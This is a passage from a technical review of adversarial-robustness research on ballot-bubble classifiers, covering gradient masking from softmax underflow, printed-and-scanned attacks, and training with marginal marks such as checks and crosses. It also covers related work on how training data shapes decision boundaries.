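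The value 0.5 recurs because half the test images are blank. A model scores exactly 0.5 when the attack turns every blank into a vote but fails on every filled bubble. The researchers report that this happened to SimpleCNN at 16/255. In a separate test on 500 blanks, all six swatch-trained models scored 0 at 16/255. The swatch-trained SVM misread all 500 blanks at 4/255, but it still read nearly all filled bubbles correctly after changes of 32/255.

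An average over both classes can therefore hide the failure that matters most in an election. Someone who tampers with ballots before voters receive them can alter only blank bubbles, and against that a model with a robust accuracy of 0.5 may offer no resistance at all. On blanks alone at 8/255, the swatch-trained VGG-16 and CaiT still scored 1.000 and SimpleCNN 0.450, while the other three scored 0. (The SimpleCNN figure doesn't fit the table above. If 55% of the blanks had flipped in the first test, the score for both classes could not have exceeded 0.725.)

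Larger models were not consistently more robust. Among the swatch-trained networks, SimpleCNN, with fewer than 29,000 parameters, was far more robust at 8/255 than Twins, which has about 2,000 times as many. But CaiT, which is as large as Twins, was among the most robust.

### Zero gradients in undefended models

The first attacks used cross-entropy, the standard loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Some of the results could not be right. The plain-trained ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of 1.000 at 255/255, a budget that allows an attack to replace the image with any other. The ResNet-20 trained with swatches appeared to grow more robust as the budget rose, from 0.168 at 4/255 to 0.647 at 16/255. VGG-16, also trained with swatches, rose from 0 at 64/255 to 0.453 at 255/255.

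A one-step attack also outperformed three stronger iterative attacks. At 255/255, it reduced the plain-trained ResNet-20's accuracy to 0, while the iterative attacks caused no errors. These are among the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Mahmood and colleagues believe that nobody had previously reported gradient masking in undefended models.

To find the cause, they ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles for each of three models and counted how often the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel. For the plain-trained ResNet-20, it was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles. For SimpleCNN, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the blanks. For the SVM, it was never zero.

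The researchers traced the zeros to the softmax function by working through two swatches by hand. Both had the label "marked" and looked much alike. ResNet-20 gave swatch A the logits 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which gives

e^49.218 ≈ 2.37 × 10²¹ and e^−48.582 ≈ 7.96 × 10⁻²²

and then divides each result by their sum. The probability of "blank" should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. But 32-bit arithmetic cannot store numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, and the computer returned 0. The probability of "marked" came out as exactly 1. The gradient at the logits, predicted minus correct probabilities, is then

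[1, 0] − [1, 0] = [0, 0]

Each earlier layer multiplies this result by its own derivatives, so the gradient is zero all the way back to the pixels.

The logits for swatch B were 18.516 and −18.059, which makes the probability of "blank" about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, small but still large enough for the computer to store. The gradient is equally small, but PGD with a per-pixel limit uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack still works. It can fail when the logits differ by more than about 87, because the smaller probability then drops below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number. Blank and filled bubbles are so easy to separate that ordinary training can push the logits that far apart.

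PyTorch, the library the researchers used, made the problem worse because by default it runs convolutions on recent Nvidia chips in a faster format with fewer digits. Turning the format off made training about ten times slower and would not have fixed the problem, since 32-bit numbers also underflow. Starting the attack from a random point would not have reliably fixed it either, because the gradient can vanish at a later step. Yu, Xu and Su (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, independently name underflow and rounding as key reasons why attacks that use cross-entropy overestimate robustness.

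The remedy was a loss that does not pass through softmax. Croce and Hein had proposed the difference of logits ratio,

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The denominator makes the loss insensitive to the scale of the logits, but a ballot classifier has only two classes and therefore no third logit. Mahmood and colleagues kept the numerator alone, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. For swatch A this gives −97.8, and its gradient with respect to the two logits is −1 and +1 however far apart they are.

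With this loss, every model's robust accuracy fell to 0 at 255/255, as it should. The correction also changed the models' ranking. At 16/255, ResNet-20 had the highest robust accuracy of the six swatch-trained models under the standard cross-entropy test, at 0.647, but it scored 0 under the corrected loss, tied with Twins for the lowest.

At 16/255, swatch training made five models weaker and VGG-16 stronger under both losses. But the amount of gradient masking differed between the two training sets. At the first step, ResNet-20 had a zero gradient for all 1,000 bubbles after plain training and for only 179 after swatch training. A comparison using the standard loss would therefore have been between a heavily masked network and a lightly masked one.

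### After printing and scanning

Mahmood and colleagues also printed altered blanks on a laser printer and scanned them. Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, which adds noise. For the four models with published figures, accuracy on unaltered bubbles fell to between 75% and 86%. They then put a denoising network in front of the classifiers, which brought accuracy back above 99% for three of the four models and to 92% for the other, an SVM.

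The table gives robust accuracy on 500 blanks at 16/255, a change the researchers judged invisible on paper. All six models were trained with swatches.

| Model | Before printing | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | 0 | 0.136 |
| Twins | 0 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0.962 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 1.000 |
| SimpleCNN | 0 | 1.000 |

Robustness on digital images poorly predicted robustness on printed ones. ResNet-20 misclassified every digital blank at a perturbation size of 4/255 but correctly classified nearly all the printed blanks at 16/255. CaiT did well on digital images at 8/255 but badly on printed ones at 16/255. The attacks did not account for the printer or the denoising network, so the printed results could overstate robustness.

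Even a robust accuracy of 90% may not be enough for elections. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that, at that level, tampering could shift the reported margin of a two-candidate race by 2.5 percentage points, assuming that 12% of voters leave the race blank and that the tampering reaches every ballot.

The printed tests add little to the comparison between training sets because the researchers left out the plain-trained models. They report that printed attacks on those models were ineffective, but give no figures. This result agrees with the digital tests for five of the models but is surprising for VGG-16, whose plain-trained version was the weaker of the two in the digital tests.

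### Whether the swatches moved the boundary

Mahmood and colleagues argue that robustness falls because a classifier that has to learn marginal marks moves its decision boundary in a way that makes attacks easier. They attribute the exception, VGG-16, to its architecture.

The boundary moved among the swatches. The plain-trained networks had classified nearly all of them as blank, while the swatch-trained networks matched the scanner's labels on most of them. The boundary may not have moved closer to ordinary blanks, though, because random noise can include some very dark pixels, so a swatch can be far from a blank in L∞, just as a thin check mark can.

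The robustness scores suggest that the boundary moved closer to both kinds of bubble. In the toy darkness example, a threshold that moves towards the blanks moves away from the filled bubbles by the same amount, but here the filled bubbles lost robustness too. At 32/255, the plain-trained SimpleCNN read all 1,000 altered bubbles correctly and the swatch-trained one read none. At 4/255, the swatch-trained ResNet-20 misread every bubble of both kinds.

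A possible reason is that all swatches reflect the same amount of light. Total darkness then cannot separate the "marked" swatches from the "blank" ones, and a model that fits their labels has to compare one part of the bubble with another. The cost is easiest to see in a linear classifier with weights w. Changing every pixel by up to ε can change its score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. If the classifier reads a blank bubble x₀ and a filled bubble x₁ correctly, their two L∞ margins therefore add up to

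w·(x₁ − x₀) / ‖w‖₁

Suppose a bubble has two pixels, both 0.05 when blank and 0.80 when filled. With weights of 1 and 1, the classifier responds to total darkness, and the margins of the blank and filled bubbles add up to 0.75. With weights of 1 and −0.5, it responds partly to where the ink is, and the margins add up to (0.75 − 0.375)/1.5 = 0.25. This is a third of the earlier total, wherever the boundary lies between the two bubbles. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the ballot networks, but it would explain why both classes became easier to flip.

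Differences in training are another possible cause. ResNet-20 trained on the plain set for 20 passes with a learning rate of 0.1, and on the combined set for 300 passes with a learning rate of 0.0005. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the network. The researchers also lowered ResNet-20's dropout, the share of internal values that training switches off at random, from 0.9 to 0.5. For SimpleCNN, the learning rate was a tenth as high on the combined set, and the number of passes rose from 20 to 100. The largest drop in the table, ResNet-20's, therefore comes from a comparison in which the training settings changed as well as the images.

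Later results show how much such settings can matter. When Kamal and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 on plain bubbles with no dropout and 60 passes, its robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 0.995 to 0.219, although a more thorough attack may account for part of the drop. The cross-entropy attack also reduced the new ResNet-20's accuracy to 0 at 255/255, so the masking may have depended on the training settings too. VGG-16 was no longer an exception, which makes its architecture a less likely explanation for the earlier difference.

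The SVM, VGG-16, CaiT and Twins are the better evidence because they used the same settings on both training sets. At 16/255, three of the four were less robust with swatches. Swatches raised VGG-16's robustness from 0 to 0.495 and lowered CaiT's from 1.000 to 0.500. When trained with swatches, these two networks were almost equally robust at both budgets.

Plain bubbles leave a wide gap between the classes, so many boundaries fit them equally well. VGG-16's boundary apparently ended up close to the bubbles, and CaiT's far from them. The swatches may have narrowed the options and left both networks with a boundary between 8/255 and 16/255 from the blanks. If so, training on swatches lowers robustness when the plain-trained boundary happened to be far away and raises it when that boundary was close. Twins fits this explanation less well, because its swatch-trained version misclassified nearly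 every bubble at 4/255.

Even the matched comparisons differed in length of training as well as the kind of image. The combined set is eleven times as large, so the same number of passes adjusts the network roughly ten times as often. A control trained on several hundred thousand extra ordinary bubbles would have separated the effect of the swatches from the effect of longer training. Each figure also appears to come from a single trained model, so it is hard to know how much the figures would change if the researchers retrained the network.

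It is doubtful how far the results apply to real ballots. Kamal and colleagues say the swatches were meant to approximate checks, crosses and pen rests, but they resemble such marks only in being hard for a light sensor to classify. Mahmood and colleagues reasonably argue that an election office cannot give up accuracy on marginal marks for the sake of robustness, but their 91% to 94% accuracy measures how well a network reproduces a scanner's reading of noise. None of the twelve models was given a check mark, so the experiment cannot show whether swatch training helps with the marks voters make.

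The swatches' labels have a related weakness. When the light sensor misses a faint check mark, that is an error by the standard of voter intent, and a network trained to agree with the sensor would learn to make the same error. The University of Connecticut group now describes the swatch dataset as superseded by *Voting Bubbles with Marginal Marks* (UConn Voter Center, 2026).

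## Check marks, crosses and pen rests added to the training set

In 2026 the Connecticut group replaced the swatches with drawings of marks that voters make. In a preprint released in March, Kamal and colleagues tested four of the six earlier classifiers: the linear SVM, VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT. They trained each once on plain bubbles and once on plain bubbles plus marginal marks. People can usually agree on what a drawn check mark means, but not on what a swatch means, so the experiment can measure accuracy on marginal marks as well as robustness.

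### Marks drawn on blank bubbles

A program drew each mark on a scan of a blank bubble from a Connecticut ballot. The UConn Voter Center lists five types of mark in its record of the dataset. Pen rests have the label "no vote", while check marks, crosses, straight scribbles and random scribbles have the label "vote".

| | Plain bubbles | Marginal marks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 28,589 | 14,090 | 42,679 |
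| Validation | 7,137 | 3,515 | 10,652 |

The validation images are new to the models, although the researchers also used them to choose the SVM's settings.

The total of 42,679 is also the size of the plain set in UConn Voter Center's older swatch dataset, probably because the marginal marks replaced blanks. If marks were drawn on 14,090 of the older set's 35,429 blanks, 21,339 would remain, or 2.94 for every filled bubble, the same ratio as in the new validation set. The combined set is therefore only 1.5 times as large as the plain set, whereas with the swatches it was eleven times as large, so longer training is a much less likely explanation for any difference this time. There are also only about 1.6 drawn "vote" marks for every real filled bubble, if the five types are equally common in the training set, as they are in the validation set.

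Kamal and colleagues describe the marks as hand-labelled, but according to the dataset's record, they sorted each type by pixel intensity and labelled only the first 100 images by eye. That is roughly 500 judgements for 17,605 drawn marks. They changed some checks and crosses from "vote" to "no vote" because the marks were too light or too ambiguous, and changed no labels for the other types. The record also lists an optical lens scanner as the source of the labels, but that can only be true of the real bubbles, since the program added the marks after scanning.

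This procedure can give similar faint marks different labels. Someone looked at the hundredth cross in the sorted list and chose its label, but the next cross was automatically labeled a "vote", even though it may look almost the same.

Kamal and colleagues also call this the first labelled ballot dataset to include voters' marginal marks. But the marks are imitations, and Barretto and colleagues had labelled 3,916 real ones by 2021.

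### Errors hidden by the overall accuracy

All four plain-trained models classified every plain bubble in the validation set correctly. They scored 90% to 92% on the combined set, partly because two thirds of it consists of plain bubbles.

ResNet-20, for example, scored 91.55%, which means it misread 900 of 10,652 images. It made no errors on plain bubbles, so all 900 were among the 3,515 marginal marks, an error rate of 25.6% on those marks. The same calculation gives the following figures for the other models.

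| Model | Plain-trained, overall accuracy | Plain-trained, marginal marks misread | Trained with marginal marks, overall accuracy | Trained with marginal marks, marginal marks misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 90.3% | 29.5% | 97.8% | 6.3% |
| VGG-16 | 92.5% | 22.8% | 99.7% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.6% | 25.6% | 99.7% | 0.9% |
| CaiT | 89.9% | 30.5% | 99.6% | 1.2% |

A program that labelled every marginal mark a "vote" would get the 703 pen rests wrong, plus any checks and crosses the researchers had relabelled. Unless they relabelled 99 or more, it would have made fewer errors than any of the four plain-trained models, which made between 802 and 1,074.

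Adding marginal marks to the training set reduced these errors by a factor of about 25 to 30 for the three networks and nearly 5 for the SVM. This is the comparison that the Humboldt study lacked, and it is strong evidence that the added images caused the improvement. VGG-16 and CaiT used the same learning rate, dropout and number of passes on both training sets. (ResNet-20 did not: it trained for 60 passes on plain bubbles and 100 on the combined set.)

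The SVM's result also helps explain why it scored only 60% on the swatches. A flat boundary can separate most drawn marks from blanks and pen rests. Rescaling the pixels and choosing a better penalty on large weights probably helped too.

### Accuracy by type of mark

Almost all of the remaining errors are on crosses. The table counts the errors of the models trained with marginal marks.

| Type | Images | SVM | CaiT | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
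|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 5,327 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filled | 1,810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pen rest | 703 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Check mark | 703 | 38 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross | 703 | 171 | 39 | 28 | 28 |
| Scribbles, both types | 1,406 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy on crosses was 75.7% for the SVM, 94.5% for CaiT and 96.0% for the other two networks. No model misread a scribble, and scribbles make up two fifths of the marginal marks, so they raise every model's average accuracy on marginal marks. Without the scribbles, the share of marginal marks misread rises from 0.9% to 1.4% for ResNet-20 and from 6.3% to 10.5% for the SVM.

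The published results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are identical in every row, and both networks have an overall accuracy of 99.72%, which is what 30 errors in 10,652 images would give. Either a copying error or failure on the same 30 images could explain the match. If some faint crosses have doubtful labels, two good networks might well agree with each other and disagree with the label. The published figures do not show whether the networks missed faint votes or counted crosses that a person had relabelled as "no vote".

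### What the error rates mean for real ballots

Marginal marks make up 33% of the validation set, far more than on real ballots. To estimate the error rate in an election, one can multiply the share of marginal marks on real ballots by the share of those marks that a model misreads.

Barretto and colleagues found marginal marks on 2.7% of all targets in Humboldt County, or 8.5% of the marks that voters made. UConn VoTeR Center's *Statistical Analysis of Post-Election Audit Data* (2026) gives a more recent figure for Connecticut, the state whose bubbles are in the dataset. It covers hand counts of 34,838 ballots from the municipal elections of November 2025. Auditors found 217,320 undisputed marks and 3,955 questionable ones (1.79% of all marks). A mark was questionable if not every auditor was sure a working scanner would count it.

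| Basis | Marginal share | Error, plain-trained models | Error, networks trained with marginal marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 33% | 7.5–10.1% | 0.28–0.39% |
| Humboldt, all targets | 2.7% | 0.62–0.82% | 0.023–0.032% |
| Humboldt, marks made | 8.5% | 1.9–2.6% | 0.07–0.10% |
| Connecticut, marks made | 1.79% | 0.41–0.55% | 0.015–0.021% |

Across all Humboldt targets, a plain-trained model would be more than 99% accurate but still misread about one in every 40 to 50 of the voters' marks. In the Connecticut audit, the plain-trained models would misread roughly 900 to 1,200 of the 3,955 questionable marks, while the networks trained with marginal marks would misread 34 to 47.

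These estimates assume that real marginal marks are as easy to read as the drawn ones and come in the same mix, that the models read plain bubbles perfectly, and that nobody reviews doubtful marks. The UConn VoTeR Center also reports that the Connecticut rate was significantly higher than in previous years because many registrars did not know how the state's new scanners would treat partly filled bubbles, and so called more marks questionable. The auditors were also judging what a scanner would do rather than what the voter meant.

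The number of errors depends heavily on the mix of marks. Crosses made up 28% of Humboldt's marginal marks (1,115 of 3,916), compared with 20% in the validation set. At ResNet-20's error rate on crosses, Humboldt's crosses alone would produce about 44 errors, or 0.030% of all targets. Another 2,708 of Humboldt's marginal marks were light, partial or crossed out. The drawn set has no light fills and nothing crossed out, though some scribbles may resemble partial fills. If the network misread one in ten of those 2,708 marks, the total would rise from about 45 errors to about 315.

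The SVM's mistakes on blanks matter more than their share of its validation errors suggests. It misread 8 of the 5,327 blanks in the validation set, which accounted for only 3% of its total errors there. At the same rate, it would count about 150 votes that nobody cast among Humboldt's 100,999 blank targets.

### Robust accuracy with and without marginal marks

Kamal and colleagues measured robustness much as in the swatch experiment. For each model and attack, they altered 1,000 plain bubbles, half blank and half filled, and used the corrected loss. Each cell below shows the figure for plain training before the arrow and the figure for training with marginal marks after it.

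| Model | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | L1, 20 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.000 → 0.500 | 1.000 → 0.500 | 1.000 → 0.500 | 1.000 → 0.500 |
| VGG-16 | 0.302 → 0.257 | 0 → 0 | 0.498 → 0.500 | 0 → 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.493 → 0.002 | 0.219 → 0 | 0.027 → 0 | 0.260 → 0 |
| CaiT | 1.000 → 0.501 | 1.000 → 0.500 | 0.496 → 0.499 | 0.999 → 0.498 |

The researchers also ran three attacks that changed only one or a few pixels. All six attacks, at the budgets they judged invisible, gave 24 comparisons between the two kinds of training. Robust accuracy was lower with marginal marks in 16 of them, the same in 6, and higher in 2, by two or three images in 1,000.

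The SVM and CaiT had fallen from 1.000 to 0.500 at 16/255 in the swatch experiment too, so two very different kinds of added image had the same effect on these models. A score of about 0.5 generally means that only the blanks flipped.

VGG-16 scored 0 at 16/255 with either training set, so the marginal marks could not have made it less robust at that budget. At smaller budgets, they lowered its score slightly in L∞ (from 0.978 to 0.914 at 4/255) and more in L1 (from 1.000 to 0.533 at a budget of 2). In L2, they raised its score from 0 to 0.880 at a budget of 1.

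That last figure is almost certainly too high. One of the attacks changes a single pixel and limits the size of the change by how much the image varies around that pixel. It cut the same network's accuracy to 0.500. A one-pixel change never exceeds 1 in L2, so the true robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1 cannot be much above 0.500. There is still a gain, but it is smaller than reported.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the unrestricted one-pixel attack, which lets the pixel take any value. ResNet-20 trained with marginal marks scored 0.998 under this attack and 0.558 under the restricted version. A less restricted attack should find at least as many errors, so unless pixels are counted differently in the two attacks, the unrestricted search missed hundreds of errors. Kamal and colleagues tuned most of their attacks until the attacks reduced a model's accuracy to 0 at the largest budget,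 then kept those settings for smaller budgets, which evidently does not guarantee a thorough search at the smallest one.

### Why the blanks became easier to flip

CaiT classified every altered bubble correctly at a perturbation of 32/255 after plain training, but misclassified nearly every blank bubble at 8/255 once marginal marks were added to the training set. This happened even though a thin, dark check mark need not bring the decision boundary close to the blanks in L∞ distance.

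Very faint drawings may be responsible for the lost robustness. Because the program drew each mark on a blank, the L∞ distance between the marked image and the original blank is the contrast of the darkest part of the stroke. If the faintest cross labelled "vote" is 16/255 darker than the paper, a classifier that reads both images correctly must have a decision boundary within 8/255 of at least one of them. UConn Voter Center's record describes some of the relabelled checks and crosses as visually imperceptible, so the program did produce marks this faint. It is unknown how many similar marks kept the label "vote". Retraining the models without the faintest drawings would show how much of the lost robustness comes from them.

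There is some evidence that the SVM's boundary changed direction as well as position, because the filled bubbles also became less robust. At 32/255, the plain-trained SVM classified all 1,000 altered bubbles correctly. The SVM trained with marginal marks had an accuracy of 0.385, misclassifying all the blanks and about 115 filled bubbles. After plain training, the L∞ margins of a blank and a filled bubble added up to more than 64/255. For those 115 or so filled bubbles, the sum is now below 36/255, because they flip within 32/255 and the blanks flip within 4/255.

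If we ignore the limits of pure black and pure white, moving the threshold alone would have left that sum unchanged, so the weights must have changed. This is probably because the SVM had to tell a cross from a pen rest by where the ink is, and so could rely less on total darkness. It is harder to tell whether the same thing happened in the networks, since they have no single set of weights to compare.

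### The same models after printing

Kamal and colleagues then printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, with 1,000 for each combination of four classifiers, six attacks and six budgets. They mixed blank and filled bubbles on each page, because scanners adjust the contrast of a page that has only blanks. A denoising network, trained partly on printed examples, cleaned the scans before the classifiers read them. The training data for all four classifiers included marginal marks. The figure before each arrow is for the digital images, and the figure after it is for the printed ones.

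| Model | L∞, 16/255 | L1, 20 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.500 → 0.583 | 0.500 → 0.603 | 0.500 → 0.552 |
| VGG-16 | 0 → 1.000 | 0.500 → 0.708 | 0 → 0.946 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 → 1.000 | 0 → 0.971 | 0 → 0.989 |
| CaiT | 0.500 → 0.540 | 0.499 → 0.501 | 0.498 → 0.503 |

ResNet-20 had the lowest robust accuracy on digital images and the highest on printed ones, while printing gave CaiT almost no protection. Mahmood and colleagues, using a different printer and swatch-trained models, had also found that printing protected ResNet-20 and VGG-16 far better than the SVM and CaiT. The protection from printing therefore seems to depend more on the classifier than on the equipment or the kind of marginal image.

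Nobody has explained it. Kamal and colleagues compared the printed alterations with the digital ones using three standard similarity measures, but none predicted which attacks would still work on paper. ResNet-20's protection is also limited, since its accuracy on printed bubbles fell from 0.989 to 0.510 when the L2 budget rose from 2 to 5.

The choice of budget probably makes CaiT look worse than it is. Six election security experts looked at printed examples for each model and picked the largest change they considered invisible. The researchers used the most common answer across all four models, which was 16/255 for L∞. But for CaiT, every expert chose 4/255 or 8/255, perhaps because the alterations to its images form a more visible pattern. At 8/255, CaiT classified 97% of the printed bubbles correctly. For L1, no expert chose a budget above 4 for CaiT. Its accuracy on printed bubbles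 was 0.746 at that budget, compared with 0.501 at the budget of 20 in the table. CaiT is still the weakest of the four models at these lower L1 budgets, but less extremely so. The panel was also small, and voters or poll workers might notice more or less than the experts did.

Small differences between the printed results mean little, because the print run itself can cause errors. CaiT scored 0.907 at 4/255 in the attack that changes only 20 pixels, but 0.999 when the attack could change all 2,000 pixels by the same amount. The weaker attack can hardly have caused the extra errors, and CaiT's score barely moved as the limit for those 20 pixels rose to 64/255. Something in that batch of printing and scanning probably lowered the score by about 9 percentage points.

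The printed tests also don't show how marginal marks in the training set affect robustness on paper. Kamal and colleagues left out the plain-trained models because they read marginal marks too poorly for use in an election. That is a sensible reason not to deploy them, but without them the printed results have no baseline.

### Adversarial training with marginal marks

An obvious next step would be to add marginal marks to the training set to improve accuracy, and use adversarial training to recover some of the lost robustness. Neither Connecticut study tried this, and no other published work on ballots appears to have done so. Mahmood and colleagues did not include it in their four recommendations in 2025. They asked vendors to disclose how their machines interpret marks, called for formal guidelines on voter intent so that researchers could build standard labelled datasets, proposed models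 that mimic human perception, and suggested that scanners could privately alert voters to marginal marks.

That last idea would let the machine avoid guessing. All four of Kamal and colleagues' classifiers had to label every mark "vote" or "no vote". Connecticut's new scanners can also classify a mark as unreadable, according to the UConn VoTeR Center. Scanners at polling places then reject the ballot, and those at central counting sites set it aside for a hand count. A network with this option might send many of the difficult crosses to a person. The option would help less against adversarial examples, which can cause a network to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

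The faint crosses would be a problem for adversarial training too. If a cross labelled "vote" is no more than 16/255 darker than the paper, changing each image by up to 8/255 is enough to make the cross and a blank identical, even though their labels differ. Someone would have to decide before training which of the faintest marks should count as votes.

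## Why training images set the distance to the boundary: digits and photographs

Faint marks in a ballot training set may leave no room for a boundary far from the blank bubbles, or the room may exist and the network may put its boundary too close anyway. The ballot experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers working with digits and photographs have come closer to doing so. They moved training images a known distance and measured how the boundary changed, and they measured how far apart images with different labels are.

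### Margins in chosen directions

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured an image's margin separately in different directions, not just towards the nearest point of the boundary. A direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as darkening the left half of a picture while lightening the right half. The margin in that direction is how much of the pattern, measured in L2, must be added before the network changes its answer.

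Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated the margins with an attack called DeepFool. It approximates the network as linear near the image, takes the shortest step to the boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the network's classification changes. They allowed the attack to move the image only in the directions under study.

The researchers began with artificial data, so they would know which direction separated the classes. Each of the 10,000 training points had 100 coordinates. One coordinate depended on the class, and the other 99 were random noise with the same distribution in both classes. They then rotated the data so that the informative direction did not line up with any single input. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify new points perfectly. The table gives its margins for 1,000 points.

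| Directions the attack could use | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that separates the classes | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 others | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| Three at random from the 99 others | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| Three at random from the whole space | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The median margin was five times as large in the 99 noise directions together as in the one informative direction. (By the paper's definition the classes lie at +5 and −5, so a boundary halfway between them would give a margin of 5. The paper describes 2.50 as half the feature size, and the points may really have been at ±2.5.)

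A network that separates the two classes must change its prediction somewhere between them, so the gap between the classes limits the margin in that direction. The noise looks the same in both classes, so training does not push the network to change its prediction when only the noise changes, and nothing limits the margin in the noise directions.

The last row of the table also helps explain why random noise is a weak test of robustness. Three random directions overlap only slightly with the informative one, so the median margin in them was 27.90, about eleven times the margin in the informative direction.

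### Changing the photographs changed the margins

Nobody knows in advance which directions separate the classes in real photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by spatial frequency. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture, and high-frequency patterns alternate from pixel to pixel. On MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even.

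To test whether this came from the networks or the images, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks with the same architecture on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, though not exactly. Since the architecture hadn't changed, the difference must have come from the data.

They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained only on these smoothed images had very large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test photographs fell by only about 3 percentage points. In the reverse test, a network trained on the original photographs classified only 27.45% of the smoothed ones correctly, because it had boundaries in the high-frequency directions and removing the fine detail pushed many images across them.

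These boundaries disappeared quickly when training continued on smoothed photographs. After a few passes, the network first trained on the original photographs also became insensitive to high frequencies.

On this account, adding check marks and crosses to the ballot training images creates new nearby boundaries as well as shifting the existing one. A network trained only on plain bubbles learns little sensitivity to thin strokes. Once some strokes are labeled "vote", its output has to change in directions where it previously had no nearby boundary.

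### A small feature can replace a wide margin

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that a network can lose far more margin than its training data require. They built points with two useful coordinates and 98 noisy ones. The first coordinate was +ε for one class and −ε for the other, where ε was small and refers to the size of the feature, not an attack budget. Along the second coordinate, the classes alternated in groups, with neighbouring groups 10 apart.

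A classifier could label every point correctly using either coordinate. The first needs only one flat boundary, but its margin can't exceed ε. The second needs a boundary between each pair of neighbouring groups, and each boundary can lie 5 away from the nearest points.

When ε was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the second coordinate. At about 0.5, it switched abruptly to using only the first. A classifier that maximised its margin would still have used the second coordinate, which allowed a margin about ten times as large. Accuracy was 100% before and after the switch, so ordinary testing would not have detected it. Repeating the experiment with other random starts gave the same result.

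Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries that leave all the points of a class in one connected region, preferably joined by straight lines. They don't claim to have ruled out other causes. Whatever the cause, moving the training points by a fraction of a unit reduced the network's margin by several units. Something similar could happen on ballots if drawn marks make a slight local difference more useful to a network than the overall darkness of the bubble, although nobody has shown that it does.

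Changing a few training images can also move the boundary. The researchers started with a CIFAR-10 network that had 90% accuracy and replaced 100 randomly chosen training photographs with adversarial examples that kept their original labels. After some further training, the accuracy was still 90%, but the boundary had moved much farther from those 100 photographs in the direction of the original attack. It had changed far less around 1,000 unaltered training photographs.

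This resembles a support vector machine, in which a few training images fix the boundary. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that the images that fix a neural network's boundary need not be the closest ones to it, which makes them much harder to find. Deleting the faintest marks from a ballot training set might therefore restore less margin than the darkness example suggests.

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, offers weaker evidence that a few images can influence the boundary. He combined each network's prediction for an image with its predictions for the three most similar training images. On ImageNet this changed only about 1% of the answers, and the changes tended to occur where similar training images were scarce. He concludes that boundaries run through regions with sparse training data, where a few examples can shape them.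 But he measured similarity by the network's internal values, not by pixels, so his results provide little evidence about margins.

### The boundary during training

The experiments above measured finished networks, but Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the margin during training. After each epoch (a full pass through the training set), they used DeepFool to estimate the average margin of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Their main results come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and they repeated the experiments on MNIST.

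Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. The decline continued even when the error rate barely changed, and it was about the same for training and test images.

The margin was already shrinking while the test error was still improving, which counts against overfitting as the cause. The networks were also large enough to combine accuracy with a large margin. When Mickisch and colleagues trained the same architectures with adversarial examples in place of half the images in each batch, the average margin stayed fairly high on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the L2 margin was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training, and the L∞ margin rose steadily. These results agree with Paiton and colleagues' 2026 measurements on CIFAR-10.

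Misclassified images may explain part of the decline in margin. They lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving towards them, since the loss is largest for mistakes. Once the boundary passes such an image, the network classifies it correctly, but with almost no margin. Borderline images are likely to be among the last that a network gets right, so the boundary should keep moving towards them late in training. Mickisch and colleagues say this can't explain the whole decline, because images that the network already classified correctly seemed to lose margin too.

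DeepFool's estimates are upper limits on the distance to the boundary, so part of the trend could come from the attack overestimating that distance more in some networks than in others. The paper's abstract also claims the effect for CIFAR-10, but according to a note at the end, those results will appear in a later version.

If the finding holds for ballots, the longer training in the swatch experiment may by itself have cost the networks some robustness.

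### When accuracy and robustness are compatible

None of these results proves that a network has to give up robustness to be accurate. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a classifier can have both if the images are r-separated, meaning that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a set, there is always a classifier that labels every image correctly and keeps the correct answer under any change smaller than r.

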